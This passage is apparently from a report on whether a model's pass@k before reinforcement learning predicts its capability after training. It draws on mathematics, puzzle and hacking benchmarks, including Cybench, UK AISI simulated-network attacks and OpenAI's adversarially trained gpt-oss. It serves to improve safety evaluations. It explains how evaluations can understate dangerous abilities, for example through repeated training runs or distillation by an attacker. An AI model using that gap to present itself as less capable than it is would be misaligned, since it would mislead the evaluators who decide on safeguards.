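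Majority vote doesn't reliably forecast a model's score after training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the most common answer among 256 attempts was right on 72.0% of the problems before training, close to the 74.2% the model scored on single attempts after training. But for the 3-billion-parameter model, majority vote scored 76.5%, and training raised the single-attempt score only to 63.6%.

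There is no reason to expect the same k to work for a larger model or a longer training run. A developer could instead choose k using results from its own earlier models. It would use one model's success counts to find the k at which pass@k matched the next model's pass@1, then check whether that k also worked for later pairs of models. This requires success counts for each task, and the same tasks, tools and token budgets for every model.

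Pass@k may be more useful for comparing models than for predicting exact scores. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved at different stages. Copies with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. The researchers cautiously suggest that measuring pass@k beforehand could show, with little compute, whether reinforcement learning is likely to work.

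Even so, the result of a single training run can depend on luck. Some of the earliest copies improved with one random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training) but not with another. Bansal and colleagues reported the successful runs for these copies, so their figures show what training can achieve more than what it achieves on average. This is more useful for a safety forecast because a developer or an attacker can also repeat a failed run.

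### Evidence that training can go further

Bansal and colleagues also challenge the idea that reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the partly trained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose substantially on school mathematics. Pass@1 for an early copy rose from about 2% to about 18%. Pass@32 fell slightly only when they trained the model on written solutions to the same questions before reinforcement learning. They suspect that training on the solutions left the model less to discover.

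That can't fully explain why Yue and colleagues found the opposite, because they also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. One difference is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and some of the reversals Yue and colleagues found appeared only after tens or hundreds of attempts. Another is that the partly trained model started out much weaker, which left more room for improvement.

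Stronger evidence comes from a longer training run in *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters that had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They trained these models on about 49,000 mathematics problems and 8,520 programming problems, with longer answers and harder problems at later stages. On recent programming-contest problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 10 percentage points higher than its starting version at every number of attempts (k) from 1 to 1,024.

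Lucky guesses are unlikely to account for this, because a program has to pass a full set of tests. The trained model solved 30 problems in one programming set and 23 in another that the starting model had failed in its first 64 attempts. The starting model may have been able to solve some of these occasionally, since 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 5%. But such rare successes can't easily explain the lead at 1,024 attempts.

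The choice of tasks probably contributed. At one stage, the researchers compared training on all 49,000 mathematics problems with training on only the 2,200 hardest, which the model had solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts. The full set raised its score on a 2024 competition from 62.2% to 63.3%, and the small set raised it to 65.9%. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from problems it always solves, so removing them leaves more of the training for tasks where it can still improve. The researchers had also removed programming problems that DeepSeek-R1 had failed eight times in a row.

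Training can also improve skills it doesn't target. After the smaller model was trained only on mathematics, its score on one set of programming problems rose from 37.6% to 44.4%. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks' AI researchers, describes a similar effect in a model that searches large collections of documents. The researchers trained it on two kinds of search, finding one item that meets several conditions and writing reports from medical research, and its scores also improved on four other kinds. A developer may therefore raise a dangerous ability without training on any dangerous task. Higher scores on tasks outside the training don't by themselves show that the model can solve problems it never could before, because greater consistency would also raise them.

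Distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, can also add abilities. Kim and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a version that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its own model. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the original Qwen model solved 56.7% of the problems within 256 attempts and no more within 512. The distilled version solved 70.0% within 256. Teaching the small model only to reason in the style of a stronger one, using problems the small model could already solve, raised its pass@1 but not its pass@256. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only if it brings new knowledge.

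A model's pass@k does not limit what the model could do after distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. This matters for models with openly available weights, because someone could later distill from a stronger model that did not exist when the evaluator ran the test.

### When a model has no successes to build on

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tries to explain why some models improve and others don't. It distinguishes a model's ability to complete a whole task, at least occasionally, from its ability to carry out each step. If a model sometimes completes the task, training can make success more frequent. If it can do each step but never combines them, ordinary reinforcement learning may have nothing to reward. If it can't do one of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

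Qu tested the idea on simple puzzles with five-digit strings. One operation moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Each puzzle required two to four operations, including both kinds. Qu trained three small models on the two operations separately, and trained some versions on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined them as well. Qu then ran 64 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles before and after reinforcement learning.

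| Model | Combined examples | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 53.3% | 86.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for safety tests. Gemma had failed all 9,600 attempts at the test puzzles, so an evaluator would have seen no sign that training would help. Qu later found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 *training* puzzles at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes seem to have been enough for training to begin. If solvable puzzles were equally rare in the test, a sample of 150 would contain none about 64% of the time.

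Whenever a model solved at least some test puzzles before reinforcement learning, its pass@1 after training was higher than its pass@64 before. In the mathematics tests, by contrast, even pass@10 was usually too high a forecast. A likely reason is that all the puzzles use the same two operations, so a model that learns to combine them on one puzzle has learned most of what it needs for the rest. Mathematics problems have less in common, so success on one may not help with the next.

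The similarity between the training tasks and the test also matters. Rath and colleagues trained versions of a small Qwen model on school mathematics, and GRPO improved pass@1 on easy competition problems outside the training set. On 100 harder problems, no trained version scored significantly better than the starting model at any k up to 16. The GRPO version beat those trained by another method with one or two attempts, but only because the others had become worse. An evaluator who compared only the trained versions could have mistaken this lead for a gain in ability.

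Most hacking tasks probably fall between these puzzles and the mathematics problems. Each target has its own flaws, but many of the steps recur, such as searching for passwords or moving from one machine to another. For tasks that a model never completes, Qu suggests giving it the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. On a simulated network, an evaluator could start the model at a later stage of the attack. If the model always fails from the beginning but usually succeeds from the halfway point, it already has many of the skills it needs, so its failures on the full task should not reassure the evaluator.

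Measuring the steps can't identify every case in advance. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 also carried out both steps almost perfectly, but without examples that combined them, they never solved a puzzle before or after training. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the steps improves a forecast based on complete successes. The measurement is still useful as a warning because it distinguishes a model that can't do the steps from one that can't yet combine them.

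### What happened on hacking tests

Published results on dangerous capabilities are much less controlled than these experiments. Between one model and the next, a developer may change the base model, the post-training, the tools and the amount of text the model writes, and the test scores reflect the combined effect. That combined effect is still the right thing to check when evaluators use pass@k to forecast what the next model will do, but they can learn little from it about post-training alone.

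Cybench provides the longest comparison. In the joint US and UK test of December 2024, o1 scored 35% on pass@1 and 45% on pass@10. In the 2026 tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.0% of its attempts.

An evaluator who used o1's pass@10 as a forecast would have correctly predicted that scores would rise but greatly underestimated the increase. Occasional successes by o1 gave advance warning on only about a tenth of the challenges. GPT-5.5 scored 49 points above o1's pass@10, and most of that gain had to come from challenges that o1 had failed ten times in a row. With more attempts, o1 could probably have solved some of these, since ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

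The two tests used different software and limits, so they don't measure exactly the same thing. The challenges are also public, and newer models may have seen solutions to them in training. But the gap between the results is very large, and ten attempts would look like an adequate forecast over this period only if these differences explained it.

A more recent comparison, on software repair, covers only a few months. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 31% of the faults in games at least once in three attempts, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 50.6% of individual attempts. Three attempts with the older model would again have given too low a forecast of the newer model's success rate. The figures are imprecise because the test included only 29 faults, and it did not measure dangerous capabilities.

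In UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, earlier results gave warning of one success but not of another. On the easier network, "The Last Ones", the best result rose from 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts to 6 in 10. The first result was good reason to expect more reliable attacks later. A rule that counts a network as solved after one success in ten attempts would have counted this one as solved both times, so the number of successes was more informative than a pass-or-fail result.

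However, with only ten attempts in each test, chance could explain the rise. If the success rate had stayed the same, the later test would have had at least six of the nine total successes about 18% of the time. On "Cooling Tower", the harder network, the result went from no completed attacks to 3 in 10, so there were no earlier complete successes to warn of the change. If a previous model also had only ten attempts, it may have been unlucky, and this change may also be smaller than it looks.

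Neither result separates the effect of post-training from other changes to the model. Only the developer can do that, by testing the saved base model and then each post-trained version with the same tools and limits. If pass@1 rises while pass@k for large k stays about the same, post-training is mostly making the model succeed more often at tasks it could already solve, and a forecast from pass@k is reasonable. If both rise, as they did for AceReason-Nemotron, the earlier pass@k will soon be out of date. It also goes out of date as soon as the developer switches to a new base model.

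Many published scores can't be used to check a forecast. In Irregular's hardest set of tests, GPT-6 Astra solved at least 52 challenges that GPT-5.6 Sol had not. Irregular didn't state how many attempts Sol made, so readers can't tell whether Sol was close to solving them.

On this evidence, when a model completes a dangerous task even once, a developer should expect later models to do it more often and should prepare the safeguards. But when a model fails ten times, the developer can't assume that the next model will fail too. In the Cybench comparison, most of the later improvement was on tasks with no earlier successes.

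### Training the model directly

A developer can learn what more post-training would do by training a copy of the model on tasks related to the danger and then testing it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss before releasing the model's weights. It used reinforcement learning to make a version as capable as it could in biology, where the model could browse the web, and in hacking, where it trained on capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI then compared this version with other models on its tests for dangerous capabilities.

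The trained version still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High capability in both areas. OpenAI said this contributed to its decision to release the weights. Testing a trained version was sensible for an open release, because a company can't withdraw published weights or prevent other people from training them further.

This kind of test avoids the problem of choosing k. It also includes what the model learns from one task that applies to another, which pass@k can't measure. For a dangerous ability that a model shows only rarely, the results of the two methods could differ greatly in either direction. Kim and colleagues found that problems with a success rate of about 1% hardly improved, while Qu's Gemma model went from no observed successes to nearly 50%.

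The result depends on the quality of the training. If a developer trains the model on tasks that are too hard, every group of attempts may fail, and the model will appear to have no potential. Bansal and colleagues' failed runs are a reason to train more than once before drawing a reassuring conclusion. Better methods may also appear later, and an outsider could add knowledge from a stronger model. OpenAI's comparison with o3 shows what its own team achieved in 2025, a lower bound on what someone could achieve with the same weights today.

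Training a copy also costs far more than making extra attempts, and it produces a model trained to be better at dangerous work, which the developer has to protect as carefully as any model above the threshold. Training a new copy for every small update is therefore impractical, but repeated attempts can help a developer decide when to do it. A model that occasionally completes a few dangerous tasks, or that can finish them from the halfway point, is a much better candidate for this training than one that fails at the individual steps.
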